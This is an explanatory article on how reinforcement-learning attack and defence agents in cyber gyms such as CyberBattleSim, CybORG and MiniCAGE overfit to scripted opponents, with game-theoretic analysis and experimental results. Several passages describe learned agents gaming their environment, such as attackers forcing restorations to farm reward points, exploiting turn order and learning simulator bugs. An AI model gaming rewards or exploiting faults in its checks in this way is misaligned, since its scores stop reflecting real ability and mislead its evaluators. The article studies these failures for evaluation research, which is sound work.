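# Overfitting of AI attack agents to predictable scripted defenders

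## What is a scripted defender, and how is an AI attacker tested against one?

A scripted defender is a program that protects a test network by following rules fixed before the test. For example, it might wipe any machine that raises an alarm, or wipe machines at random. Researchers use scripted defenders as opponents for attack agents, which are AI systems that try to break into a test network and move through it. An attack agent that repeatedly meets the same scripted defender can pick up habits that raise its score against that defender but do not help, or even hurt, against others. This is called overfitting to an opponent. The agent's score may then be higher than it would be against a person who watches the attack and changes tactics.

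The field took its vocabulary from security exercises, in which a red team attacks a network and a blue team defends it. An attack agent is also called a red agent, and a defence agent, which can be a program or an AI system, is called a blue agent. In *Automated Cyber Defence*, a review of this research, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways to build the network on which the agents compete. In a simulated network, code stands in for the machines and tracks the state of each one. An emulated network consists of virtual machines, which are complete computers that run as software on a larger computer.

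A cyber gym is a simplified simulated network in which agents train over many thousands of steps. A cyber range is a network of real or virtual machines for exercises and tests. Researchers sometimes copy one into the other. *The MAL Simulator* (2026) used an inventory of the hosts in a network of 37 virtual machines in the cyber range CRATE to build 30 simulated scenarios for training both an attack agent and a defence agent.

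At each step in a cyber gym, the agent receives an observation, usually an incomplete one, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule, written or learned, for choosing an action based on what it observes. The gym then returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. An episode is one run from the starting state to the last step, and a reset returns the network and the defender to that starting state. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm plays many episodes and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to the most reward over a whole episode.

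### The defender inside CyberBattleSim

Microsoft released CyberBattleSim in 2021 as a training environment for attack agents. Microsoft's announcement, *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), describes a game in which the attacker already controls one machine and has to spread through a network it can only partly see. Vulnerabilities are abstract, each with a probability of success and an outcome such as a leaked password, so no real attack code runs. The agent earns points for the machines it captures. In an example from *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), a domain controller (the server that manages an organisation's accounts) is worth 100 points and a workstation 10.

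*A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (Kunz, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) describes the defender that comes with the gym. In each step, after the attacker acts, the defender can pick a machine at random and try to reimage it, which means wiping it and installing a clean copy of its software. The attempt succeeds with a preset probability. A certain share of the network must stay available at all times, so the defender cannot lock the attacker out by reimaging everything at once.

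C-CyberBattleSim, a later extension of the gym, has a defender adapted from the original. Its manual page *Static Defenders* describes the rule. Each time the attacker has taken a set number of actions, the defender picks machines at random, up to a fixed number. If the attacker is present on one of them, the defender detects it with a fixed probability. The machine then goes offline for a fixed number of steps and comes back clean, unless the attacker has evaded the defences there. The defender observes only whether the attacker is on the machines it picked, and it picks at random each time, so a machine that the attacker has retaken five times is no more likely to be picked than one it has never touched.

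Experimenters can also leave the built-in defender switched off. *Unveiling the Black Box* treats CyberBattleSim as a gym with no adaptive defender, where the defence consists of the network's static configuration, access rules and vulnerability placement. Kunz and colleagues likewise count the reimaging program as part of the environment rather than as an agent.

### Monitor and Restore in CybORG

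*Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023) notes that CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, lets agents play as attackers, defenders or both. Researchers mostly use it to train defenders, because it underlies the CAGE challenges (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation), a series of public contests. Contestants submit a defence agent, and the organisers score it against scripted attackers, which is the reverse of testing an attack agent against a scripted defender. Most of the measured cases of overfitting between cyber agents involve defenders facing scripted attackers.

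Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second contest, CAGE 2, in detail. Its network supports a factory and has three parts: user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational section with one critical server. The attacker begins each episode in full control of one user machine and tries to reach the critical server and disrupt it. The organisers wrote three attackers. B-line starts with a map of the network and takes the shortest route to the critical server. Meander has no map, and it tries to take over every machine in one part before it moves on to the next. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can recognise peace. At each step the defence agent receives the reward

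R = −0.1 (h − 1) − s − r − 10 d

where h is the number of hosts and s the number of servers under the attacker's full control, r is 1 if the defender has just restored a machine, and d is 1 if the attacker has just disrupted the critical server. The subtraction of 1 from h accounts for the attacker's first machine, which the defender cannot clean. A perfect defence scores 0, and everything else is negative.

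CybORG also contains scripted defenders, including Monitor and Restore. Monitor collects alerts from the network and never intervenes. Restore restores any machine that shows signs of an intruder. According to *Restore*, a documentation page for the fourth CAGE Challenge, this action "reimages a host, removing all malicious activity". *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) likens the restore-only baseline of CAGE 2 to an immediate response to a known alert. The baseline looks only at the previous observation and takes about 6 microseconds to decide.

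Both scripts are weak defenders. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, tested each against B-line in an extended version of CAGE 2 and counted how often the attacker disrupted a critical server. Over 100 episodes, the average was 964 disruptions under Monitor and 837 under Restore, so cleaning up after alerts prevented only about one in eight. Three defence agents that the team trained by reinforcement learning reduced the average to 99, 29 and 2. Because B-line is itself a script, these figures compare defenders and don't show how a learned attacker would perform. They do suggest that an attack agent needs little skill to do well against the scripts that come with the gym.

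### From fixed scripts to human opponents

Defenders differ in how far their behaviour can change. A deterministic script always responds to the same observation in the same way, so anyone who has seen a response once can predict it the next time. For example, a script might restore any machine that raised an alert in the last step.

A randomised script leaves some of its choices to chance. The defender in CyberBattleSim works this way. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) uses a randomised script for the attacker, which launches a basic attack 90% of the time and does nothing the other 10%. An opponent can't predict each step of such a script with certainty, but it can learn the probabilities, because they are the same in every episode. For example, if a defender picks one of ten machines at random in every step and reimages it successfully half the time, any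 given machine faces a 5% risk per step. A captured machine then lasts 20 steps on average and has about a 60% chance of surviving ten. An attack policy can adapt to those odds by, for instance, finishing its work on a captured machine well within 20 steps. If the defender's designers raised the risk to 20%, the average would drop to five steps, and the same policy would keep losing machines before it finished.

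A script can also switch from one strategy to another at a random time. *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, a 2026 paper on CAGE 2, describes a scripted attacker called RedSwitch, which Potteiger and colleagues introduced. RedSwitch starts with the Meander strategy and changes to B-line after a random number of steps. The two strategies and their order stay the same.

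A frozen defender follows a learned policy that does not change during the test. Kunz and colleagues added a learning defender to CyberBattleSim. It sees which machines the attacker has infected, the state of the firewall rules and the running services, and it can reimage machines, block or allow traffic, and stop or start services. Its reward is the negative of the attacker's last reward. If it lets network availability fall below 60%, it loses the game and receives a 5,000-point penalty. The team found that such a defender needed at least 300,000 training steps before it reliably stayed within that limit. Once training stops, its policy is as fixed as a script but much harder to read, because it is stored in a neural network's weights rather than in code a programmer wrote.

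All these defenders react to something, as Restore does to an alert and a trained network does to an infected machine. An adaptive defender, human or AI, also changes how it reacts based on the attacker it faces. Kunz and colleagues came close to this by training an attack agent and a defence agent jointly, so that each kept learning while the other changed. But that defence agent adapts only while it keeps learning. If the experimenters stop the learning before the test, the attack agent again faces a defender whose way of reacting is fixed.

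The least scripted defender is a person in free play, who decides what to do as the attack unfolds. CybORG has limited support for this. CAGE Challenge's *Agents*, the guide to the agents of the fourth contest, describes a keyboard agent that lets a person choose each action from a menu, although the raw observations can be hard to follow. According to the guide, the fourth contest supplies no defence agents, since building one is the contestants' task. Anyone testing an attacker in that version has to bring a defender.

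### Why evaluators use scripts

Kunz and colleagues point out that exercises between human teams need long preparation and highly skilled staff, though they think such exercises will always have a place because attack and defence both call for ingenuity. Human teams also can't play as many episodes as a cyber gym can run. In CAGE 2, the organisers ran every submitted defence agent for 1,000 episodes against each of the three scripted attackers at each of three lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps), for a total of 9,000 episodes and 540,000 steps per submission. A person who took ten seconds over each step would need 1,500 hours.

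Slow machines are also a constraint. Wolk and colleagues cite an attack agent that trained on a small network of virtual machines, where one episode lasted 20 to 30 minutes. A million episodes run one after another would take at least 38 years. This is a reason to train in a simulator, which can run at full speed only if the opponent can keep up.

A script is also repeatable. The example runs in the CAGE documentation start with a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, so that an evaluator can replay an episode. Every model faces the same script, so a difference between two attack agents' scores comes from the agents or from luck, and running more episodes reduces the effect of luck. A human defender will be better prepared for the second agent, or more tired, after a day against the first.

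### How an attacker meets the defender before its final score

A scripted defender's fixed behavior makes scores comparable, but it also gives an attack agent something to learn. The agent can learn this behavior in three ways, the simplest of which is through training. CyberBattleSim, for example, has a built-in defender that the attacker plays against while it learns. If the evaluator uses the same defender for the final test, the attacker is tested against an opponent that has already shaped its policy.

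Tuning by the developers is easier to overlook. Developers choose the settings of the learning algorithm, and for an agent built on a language model they write the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Whenever they try two versions against the defender and keep the one that scores better, some information about that defender passes into the agent, even if the model never trained on it. In C-CyberBattleSim, users can switch on the same static defender for training, for the search for good settings and for the final evaluation. Wolk and colleagues did something similar on the defence side. Two of their CAGE 2 entries combined several trained models by vote and broke ties using each model's score on the contest's own test procedure.

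The remaining way to overfit is through repeated attempts, which is possible even if the agent's developers have never seen the defender. The attempt budget is the number of tries an attacker gets at a task before it is scored. Microsoft's article gives a human example from a toy network in CyberBattleSim. A person needs about 50 operations on average to win on the first attempt, while the best possible attack takes about 20, and a player who returns to the same network can soon remember the right sequence. That player has memorised the network, but an attacker can also memorise a fixed defender. Resetting the environment between attempts does not prevent this if the agent keeps its notes, because the same defender returns.

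## Why can an attacker learn a fixed defender?

An attack agent in a cyber gym learns about its defender only through changes in the network, such as a captured machine being wiped. Suppose a scripted defender has a 5% chance of wiping each machine in each step. The attacker would see the same thing if there were no defender and each machine had a 5% chance of crashing and reinstalling itself in each step. A learning algorithm that can handle unreliable machines can therefore handle this defender without modeling an opponent.

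### How a fixed defender becomes part of the environment

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which models one agent acting in the world. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each move, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that the model assumes stationarity, meaning that these probabilities and rewards do not change over time.

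With a defender in the network, the next state depends on what both sides do. Let T(s′ | s, x, y) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the attacker takes action x and the defender takes action y. Let d(y | s) be the probability that the defender chooses y in state s. The attacker's action x then leads to s′ with probability

T_d(s′ | s, x) = Σ_y d(y | s) T(s′ | s, x, y)

The sum runs over everything the defender might do and weights each action by its probability, so the result depends only on the state and the attacker's action. The same averaging gives the attacker's expected reward. If d never changes, neither does T_d, and the attacker has an ordinary single-agent task. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues also conclude that single-agent learning algorithms suffice when the opponents don't learn, even if the opponents choose their actions at random.

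The state has to include everything the defender's rule depends on. For example, it must include the last step's alerts if the script restores a machine in response to them, or a counter if the script acts after every tenth attacker action. An attacker that sees only part of this state has a harder task, but more episodes still give it more information about the defender's rule, because the rule doesn't change.

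Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, shows where such training leads. It keeps an estimate Q(s, x) of the total future reward from taking action x in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate a little towards what happened:

Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α [r + γ max_x′ Q(s′, x′) − Q(s, x)]

Here r is the reward just received, α sets the size of the correction, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The estimates converge to the true values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks in a suitable way. An attacker that then always takes the highest-valued action plays a best response, the policy that does best against this particular defender. Larger games need neural networks instead of a table, which have no such guarantee of convergence but are trained towards the same target.

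The argument also covers defenders that learn and are then frozen. *AWESOME* proves that the learning algorithm of the same name converges to a best response with probability 1 if all the other players use fixed strategies from some round onward. A defender that trained for months is therefore open to the same kind of learning once its developers freeze it.

Game theorists use this effect on purpose. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys a family of methods that build a pool of policies for each player. In each round, the method fixes the opponents' policies, which makes the environment stationary, and trains a best response to them. Training an attack agent against one scripted defender is the same computation a researcher would run to find out how badly that defender can lose.

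### Why the argument fails against a defender that learns

If the defender also learns, d changes during training, and T_d changes with it. The attacker's estimates then average over earlier versions of the defender. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe this as a moving target, and the guarantees for single-agent learning no longer hold. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls the same problem "policy drift" and adds that the attacker also has to model what the defender will do, what the defender expects the attacker to do, and so on without end.

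Training may never settle when the attacker and defender both learn. McDonald (2023) trained both sides in CybORG for the thesis *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* and calls this a strategic cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, two naive learners move from rock to paper to scissors and back, because each choice beats the previous one and loses to the next.

McDonald found such a cycle in a small CybORG network. The attacker earned 10 points for disrupting the critical server and 1 point each time the defender restored a machine, the same values as in CAGE 2. Once the attacker had limited access to the server, it could try to escalate to full control. Early attackers always did, so defence agents learned to restore the server immediately, which cancelled the escalation. Later attackers stopped escalating and captured the server again every turn, earning a point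 for each restoration they forced. If the defender stops restoring so quickly, escalation becomes profitable again. The two sides could escape the cycle only by choosing among these moves at random, with suitable probabilities.

A scripted defender never changes its strategy to continue such a cycle, so the attacker can settle on whatever beats the script. Training doesn't reward it for preparing for a counter-strategy.

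### Best response, game value and exploitability

*Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) treats a complete policy, such as a trained neural network, as a single choice in a game. An evaluator can then use a table to measure how much an attacker depends on one defender. The table has a row for every attacker policy a and a column for every defender policy d. Each entry V(a, d) is the attacker's expected score when the two meet, which the evaluator estimates by averaging scores over many episodes.

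A best response to defender d is the policy with the highest entry in that defender's column:

BR(d) = argmax_a V(a, d)

The game value is the highest score that an attacker can guarantee:

V* = max_a min_d V(a, d)

The inner minimum is the attacker's score against the defender that lowers it most, and the outer maximum selects the attacker policy with the highest worst-case score. Policies may include random choices, and the worst-case defender knows the attacker's probabilities but not the outcome of each draw. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call the guaranteed score a player's security level.

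Exploitability measures how far an attacker falls short of that guarantee:

exploitability(a) = V* − min_d V(a, d)

An attacker with an exploitability of 0 does as well in its worst case as any attacker can. Researchers can't list every possible defender in a cyber gym, so they have to search for the one that is worst for the attacker, and an imperfect search underestimates the attacker's exploitability.

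The literature also uses "exploitability" for a property of a pair of policies. Bighashdel and colleagues define a player's regret as the amount it could gain by switching policy while its opponent's policy stays fixed. They note that in two-player zero-sum games, exploitability often means the sum of both players' regrets. Lanier and colleagues use the larger of the two regrets. Both measures depend on the defender's policy as well as the attacker's. An attacker that has learned a best response to a script has no regret, because regret is measured with the script fixed, but its exploitability as defined above may be large.

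The game value V* is also defined for a defender who cares only about lowering the attacker's score. Lanier and colleagues let the two sides value the same outcome differently. A company might tolerate an intruder on a minor machine because wiping the machine would interrupt work. The attacker can still guarantee a score of V* against such a company, but may do better in practice.

### Three routes and one guard

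Suppose a network has three routes to its critical server. In each episode, the attacker picks one route and the defender guards one. The attacker scores 1 on an unguarded route and 0 on the guarded one. An attacker that picks uniformly at random scores 2/3 on average, whatever the defender does.

No attacker can guarantee more than this. If it takes the three routes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, a defender who knows these probabilities will guard the most likely route, and the attacker scores 1 − max(p₁, p₂, p₃). The probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/3 and the attacker can guarantee at most 2/3. The game value V* is therefore 2/3.

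Suppose the scripted defender always guards route 1. A learning attacker starts with an estimate of 0 for each route and, after each attack, moves that route's estimate halfway towards the result, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Apart from an occasional random trial, it picks the route with the highest estimate. If its first success comes on route 2, it therefore settles there and scores 1 on each attack there. The estimate for route 2 rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875, while the estimate for route 1 stays at 0. Route 3 would work just as well, but the attacker gains nothing by switching.

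A defender who notices the pattern guards route 2 and holds the attacker to 0. The trained attacker's exploitability is therefore 2/3 − 0 = 2/3, the highest possible in this game. It scores 1 against the script, 1 point above its guaranteed score of 0. Of that gap, 1/3 comes from the script's predictability and 2/3 from the attacker's own.

| Attacker | Score against the script | Score against a random guard | Worst-case score | Exploitability |
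|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always route 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Route 2 or 3, equal chances | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Any route, equal chances | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

The script ranks the attacker with the best guarantee last and doesn't distinguish between the other two, although one is four times as exploitable as the other. An attacker has nothing to learn about a guard that picks each route with equal probability, but every attacker scores 2/3 against that guard, so it can't be used to rank them either. A biased random script can be exploited, though less than a fixed one. If it guards the routes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, an attacker that always takes the last route scores 0.8.

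McDonald ran a comparable test on the attack side. He first trained 100 generations of attackers and defenders, each against the whole pool of earlier opponents. He then froze the best defender and trained a new attacker against it alone, for 100 rounds of 5,120 games. This attacker chose the same action every time in almost every situation. Over 1,000 games against the frozen defender, it averaged 5.38 points, compared with 4.79 for the best attacker from the pool. Against a defender that acted at random, it did worse than the pool attacker, averaging 12.24 points compared with 15.43.

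The gain was small because the frozen defender was already close to optimal. An attacker would have more to learn from a crude script. McDonald did not train a defender against the dedicated attacker, so that attacker's exploitability remains unknown. The dedicated attacker also outperformed the pool attacker, 4.98 to 4.02, against another trained defender, but that defender had trained specifically to stop the pool attacker.

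### Habits that an attacker can learn

Unlike the guard on route 1, who has a single habit, defenders in cyber gyms are predictable in many ways, including their timing. If the static defender in C-CyberBattleSim acts after every ten attacker actions, an attacker that captures a machine just after one check has about ten actions before the next. The end of the episode is predictable too. McDonald's agents could see how many steps remained, and the defence agent might let an attacker escalate in the last step if the escalation no longer changed the result.

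An attacker can also learn the order of a defender's checks. If a defender reimages ten machines in a fixed rotation, one per step, it won't reimage a machine again for nine steps after cleaning it. If it picked machines at random instead, the chance of nine undisturbed steps would be 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Decoys, which are fake services that make an attack fail, can also follow a fixed order. MiniCAGE, a fast reimplementation of CAGE 2, has a single decoy action per machine, which always deploys the strongest decoy available there. An attacker could learn which fake service to expect on each machine.

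A trigger is an event that always produces the same response. For example, CybORG's Restore script responds to every alert with a restoration. If the game deducts points from the defender for each restoration, an attacker can score by triggering the script repeatedly. McDonald's attackers exploited a learned defender in the same way.

Some parts of a network draw little or no attention from the defender. In *The MAL Simulator*, scripted attackers chose each attack path about equally often, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning preferred the path through software vulnerabilities, which had fewer steps that a defender could observe. All the defence agents did much worse against this attacker, and the paper suggests that its choice of path may be the reason. That path was also faster, so it is unclear how much of the attacker's advantage came from having fewer observable steps.

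Availability rules limit what the defender can do. Suppose CyberBattleSim's defender must keep 60% of ten machines running. Once four are offline, the defender can't take down a fifth, so the attacker can work on the other six without risk until one of the four returns.

In CybORG, both sides choose their actions at the same time, and turn order decides which one takes effect when they conflict. According to Ecosyste.ms' *cyborg_plus_plus*, a catalogue page that reproduces a developer guide to CAGE 2, restoring a machine overrides an attacker's attempt to escalate on it, but an exploit overrides the restoration. McDonald's attackers sometimes exploited a machine they already controlled, because this let them keep it if the defender restored it in the same step.

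### Faults in the simulator

An attacker can also learn errors in the simulator's code. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) reported various bugs in the CAGE 2 version of CybORG and released a corrected copy. The simulator mistook one type of decoy for another, the defender could not remove a third type, and some machines were immune to attacks that should have worked on them. The defender's reward should have fallen whenever the attacker compromised a machine, but only certain types of attack reliably triggered the penalty. The defender's observations also missed attacks far more often on some machines than on others.

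The developer guide also describes a fault in Remove, an action that evicts an intruder with low-level access. The simulator always reported that Remove had succeeded, even when it had failed. Remove also failed whenever the intruder had come in through a service running under a fully privileged account, although this may be intentional, according to the guide.

Emerson and colleagues think the bugs probably influenced defence agents' strategies. McDonald saw something similar in an earlier CybORG scenario. The Remove action seemed to work much less often than it should, possibly because of McDonald's own changes to the code. The trained defence agent used it on only one machine, where it was reliable. Only 7 of the agent's 16 actions played a significant role.

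The same faults could help an attack agent, although Emerson and colleagues did not test this. If an attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, it would learn to prefer attacks that reliably trigger the penalty and machines where the defender often misses an intrusion. These preferences would raise its score in the faulty version but would not help it against a real network.

MiniCAGE speeds up such learning. Researchers can train attackers in it as well as defenders, and it runs up to about 1,000 times faster than the original when many games run in parallel. To check that it behaves like the original, Emerson and colleagues ran six pairs of scripted attackers and defenders for 500 episodes each, and the scores in the two versions matched almost perfectly. They argue that together these pairs explore everything the agents can do. The check is weaker evidence about trained attackers,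 which may combine actions in ways that no script does.

Such errors also occur in gyms other than CybORG. Stratosphere IPS's *NetSecGame v0.2.0*, the release notes for another simulated network game, describes a sign error that could give defenders the wrong reward after a false alarm.

### Is it a legitimate skill to learn a defender's habits?

One could object that attackers are supposed to study their targets. McDonald describes real attackers who spend long periods on reconnaissance and then choose the quietest or fastest technique. Security teams have habits too. McDonald also says monitoring tools produce so many false alarms that analysts can rarely examine every alert. An attacker that learns to hide among routine alerts has therefore learned something true about most security teams.

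The objection is right about habits that exist outside the test, but a real network has neither turns nor CybORG's bugs. McDonald calls the division of time into steps perhaps the most serious abstraction that the trained agents exploited, and doesn't expect their policies to work on a real network. Other habits are partly real. A company has to keep its services running, so its defenders will hesitate to shut down many machines at once, but the exact 60% limit that an attacker learns comes from a settings file.

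*Trident* (2026) describes an attack agent, trained in another simulated network called CyberWheel, that learned to abandon a suspicious machine after repeated failures, which helped it avoid decoys. This habit could carry over to real networks, which also contain decoys. The paper also argues that defence agents trained only against scripted attackers respond to those attackers' fixed behaviour and are left with blind spots.

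Whether an attacker can adapt to a new defender depends partly on how it learns. With opponent modelling, an agent estimates its opponent's policy from what has happened so far and responds to the estimate, so it could do the same with a defender it had never faced. Ordinary reinforcement learning against a script ignores the opponent, which puts it in the simplest of the five categories that Hernandez-Leal and colleagues use. The finished policy contains a response to the script's habit but no method for finding another defender's habits. McDonald's attackers needed at least 138,000 games to train, and no real security team would allow that many practice runs.

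Exploitability can also be too strict a standard. McDonald notes that an attacker trained for the worst case plays conservatively and gives up larger gains that are available only against some opponents. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues cite experiments in which people often don't play as game theory prescribes, so a human defender may well have weaknesses worth attacking.

In the three-route game, an attacker can guarantee itself an average of 2/3 per attack. If it always takes route 2 while the defender stays on route 1, it gets 1/3 more than that per attack. Once the defender moves to route 2, the attacker gets 2/3 less than the guarantee per attack until it changes route. Exploiting the defender's habit is therefore worthwhile only if the defender takes at least twice as many attacks to adapt as the attacker does. An attacker whose learning stopped before the test never adapts, so its losses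 keep growing if the defender stays on route 2.

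## Do cyber agents trained against one scripted opponent fail against others?

Cyber agents trained against one scripted opponent often fail against others, sometimes even weaker ones. Almost all the evidence comes from defence agents. Researchers train a defender against one scripted attacker, freeze it, and then test it against an attacker that behaves differently. Attack agents trained against a scripted defender are in a similar position, but researchers have rarely tested them this way.

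### Defenders that trained on one attacker

McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) trained three types of defence agent in MiniCAGE, the fast reimplementation of CAGE 2, for *SoK*, their review of common mistakes in security research that uses reinforcement learning. One type trained against only B-line, another against only Meander, and the third against both. The team then tested each type against B-line, Meander and a mixture of the two. As in CAGE 2, a perfect defence scores 0. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval for each average score.

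| Training attacker | Test against B-line | Test against Meander | Test against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 (−20.9 to −17.2) | −104.1 (−120.7 to −87.6) | −61.4 (−70.5 to −52.3) |
| Meander | −79.0 (−97.2 to −60.9) | −61.0 (−74.7 to −47.3) | −70.2 (−83.5 to −56.9) |
| Both | −40.2 (−47.1 to −33.4) | −79.2 (−86.5 to −71.9) | −60.2 (−65.8 to −54.7) |

The defender trained against B-line lost 104.1 points to Meander, more than five times as many as it lost to B-line. Overfitting doesn't explain all of that gap, because Meander was the harder opponent in this experiment. Even the defenders trained against Meander lost 61.0 points to it. It is fairer to compare defenders facing the same attacker. Against Meander, the B-line-trained defender lost 43 more points than the Meander-trained defenders, and against B-line, the Meander-trained defenders lost 60 more points than the B-line-trained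 one.

The Meander defender's scores of −61.0 and −79.0 are similar, with overlapping intervals, mainly because both are poor. A defender trained on B-line did 60 points better against B-line. Comparing scores along the row would therefore also give the wrong impression that the Meander defender copes well with a new attacker.

McFadden and colleagues conclude that the defender with mixed training outperforms the specialists both against unfamiliar attackers and on the mixed test. The table supports the claim about unfamiliar attackers. The mixed defender lost about half as many points to B-line as the Meander defender did, and it scored better than the B-line defender against Meander. On the mixed test, it led the B-line defender by only 1.2 points. Their intervals overlap almost completely, and the mixed defender's interval also overlaps the Meander defender's. Each specialist scored better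 than the mixed defender against the attacker it was trained on, by 21.2 points for B-line and 18.2 for Meander, although the intervals for Meander overlap slightly.

The scores on the mixed test are almost exactly the averages of the other two columns, which is what one would expect if each attacker played half the episodes. The ranking therefore depends on that share. If B-line plays a share p of the episodes, the expected scores are

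B-line defender: −19.0 p − 104.1 (1 − p)

Meander defender: −79.0 p − 61.0 (1 − p)

Mixed defender: −40.2 p − 79.2 (1 − p)

The mixed defender does best only if p, the share of B-line episodes, is between about 0.32 and 0.54. Below that range the Meander defender does best, and above it the B-line defender does. The mixed defender's worst case is also no better than the Meander defender's, with a loss of 79.2 points against the harder of its two opponents compared with 79.0.

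McFadden and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations, and the defenders were probably not very strong. A Meander specialist in their experiments lost 61.0 points, while five of the six agents that Wolk and colleagues tested in the original contest lost between 18 and 25 points to Meander over 100 steps. The contest ran on the older simulator with its bugs, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the specialist had much left to learn. Better-trained defenders might rank differently.

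### A change of turn order

McFadden and colleagues also tested whether defenders come to rely on the turn order within each step. Defenders trained to move first scored −17.2 when they still moved first and −72.7 when the attacker moved first, with nothing else changed.

The reverse change lowered scores much less. Defenders trained with the attacker moving first scored −15.8 in that order and −21.0 in the other. When the order was random, they scored −18.3, while defenders trained on a random order scored −24.6, and the intervals don't overlap. The most robust defenders in this experiment had therefore trained only in the order that was harder for the defender.

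The asymmetry may come from a delay. A defence agent chooses its action from what it saw at the end of the previous step, so if the attacker moves first, the network has already changed by the time the defender acts. A defender trained with this delay has to prepare for moves it hasn't seen, and that preparation also works when the defender moves first. A defender that always moved first in training has no reason to learn this. McFadden and colleagues did not test this explanation.

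The order also affects what the defender learns about an attack. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, point out that an attacker can capture a machine and lose it again within one step, leaving no trace in the observation or reward at the end of the step. Their own score therefore uses the largest number of machines compromised at any point in the step, so it counts three if three were compromised halfway through and two at the end.

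Papers also differ on which side moves first by default. Bates and colleagues treat attacker-first as standard in CAGE 2, while McFadden and colleagues call defender-first MiniCAGE's original order. Developers can easily overlook turn order, although one group of defenders lost 55 points because of it. An attack agent could come to depend on it in the same way.

### How common is a fixed opponent?

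McFadden and colleagues also examined 66 papers from 2018 to 2025 that mainly used deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network, on a security problem. They judged that 23 (34.9%) failed to deal with changing conditions that were part of the problem. Another 13 dealt with some of the changes, and the remaining 30 either handled them adequately or had none to handle. The papers most often ignored changes in the behaviour of other actors, such as the attacker in network defence research.

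Two reviewers judged each paper independently and chose the milder verdict when the evidence was ambiguous, so the count for these 66 papers is more likely to be too low than too high. But it is limited evidence about cyber gyms, because only seven of the papers are about autonomous network defence and six about penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). Most of the rest are about malware, intrusion detection or software testing. The review also excluded multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn at once, so it would have left out many of the studies whose opponents change.

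### The Cardiff entry and the slowed attacker

The team from Cardiff University won CAGE 2 with a total score of −54.57, ahead of Wolk and colleagues' best entry at −57.14. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025), the Cardiff team trained one specialist against B-line and another against Meander, and a hand-written rule chose between them. This suited the contest well, because its only active attackers were B-line and Meander.

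King and colleagues then built slower versions of both attackers. On each turn, the slow version had a 50% chance of doing nothing and otherwise made the same move as the original. They compare this to a defence agent that trained against automated attackers and then met a slower human. The slower attackers are weaker, so a defender with a sound general strategy should do at least as well against them as against the originals.

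The Cardiff entry's score got worse by 1,982% in the worst case. When the slowed Meander attacked, the rule misidentified it as B-line and chose the B-line specialist. In the MiniCAGE results, a B-line defender facing Meander produced the worst score in the table. If King and colleagues measured the percentage from the Cardiff entry's usual −16.60 against Meander over 100 steps, the new score was about −346. By comparison, the contest's simple restore-only script lost about 193 points to the normal Meander.

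The recognition rule had learned nothing about slow attackers and had no third option for unfamiliar ones. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, found a similar dependence when the network changed halfway through an episode. They paired two agents, each trained on one of the two networks. The pair did about as well as a single agent with broader training if the switch between them came at the right moment.

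Wolk and colleagues tried to avoid overfitting by picking B-line or Meander at random for each training episode, but their agents still did worse overall against a new attacker strategy that was less efficient than either. A comparison with another defender they trained, which knew which attacker it faced and received no false or missing alerts, helps explain why. Over 100 steps against B-line, this informed defender scored −14.94, while their best contest entry scored −11.5 despite noisy alerts and not knowing the attacker. Against Meander, the informed defender did better, scoring −15.18 to the contest entry's −19.45.

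Wolk and colleagues think the reason is that B-line follows a fixed path, so a defender can anticipate its moves and has less need of accurate alerts. If so, a defender's skill against B-line is partly knowledge of one route. Mostly default training settings may also have held the informed defender back. Another of their agents, trained far more on Meander than on B-line, was their best against Meander over 100 steps but among their worst against B-line.

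### Defenders that see the network as a graph

A conventional CAGE 2 agent observes a list of 52 bits, four for each of the 13 hosts. Each host always has the same position in the list, so the neural network can learn facts about a position, such as that the attack usually reaches it next. King and colleagues instead represent the computer network as a graph, with nodes for hosts, connections, files and subnets (the parts of the network), and lines between related nodes. The agent uses the same formula to compute a description of each host from the host itself and its neighbours, then scores each possible action on each host. Renumbering the hosts therefore makes no difference, and adding a host only adds more actions to score.

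King and colleagues also built a hybrid that reads the graph but returns the results to a list with a fixed place for each host. In the standard contest test, all three of their agents did slightly worse than the Cardiff entry. The hybrid scored −57.30, and the two agents without fixed places scored −60.14 and −62.08. The agents had trained against B-line and Meander with equal probability.

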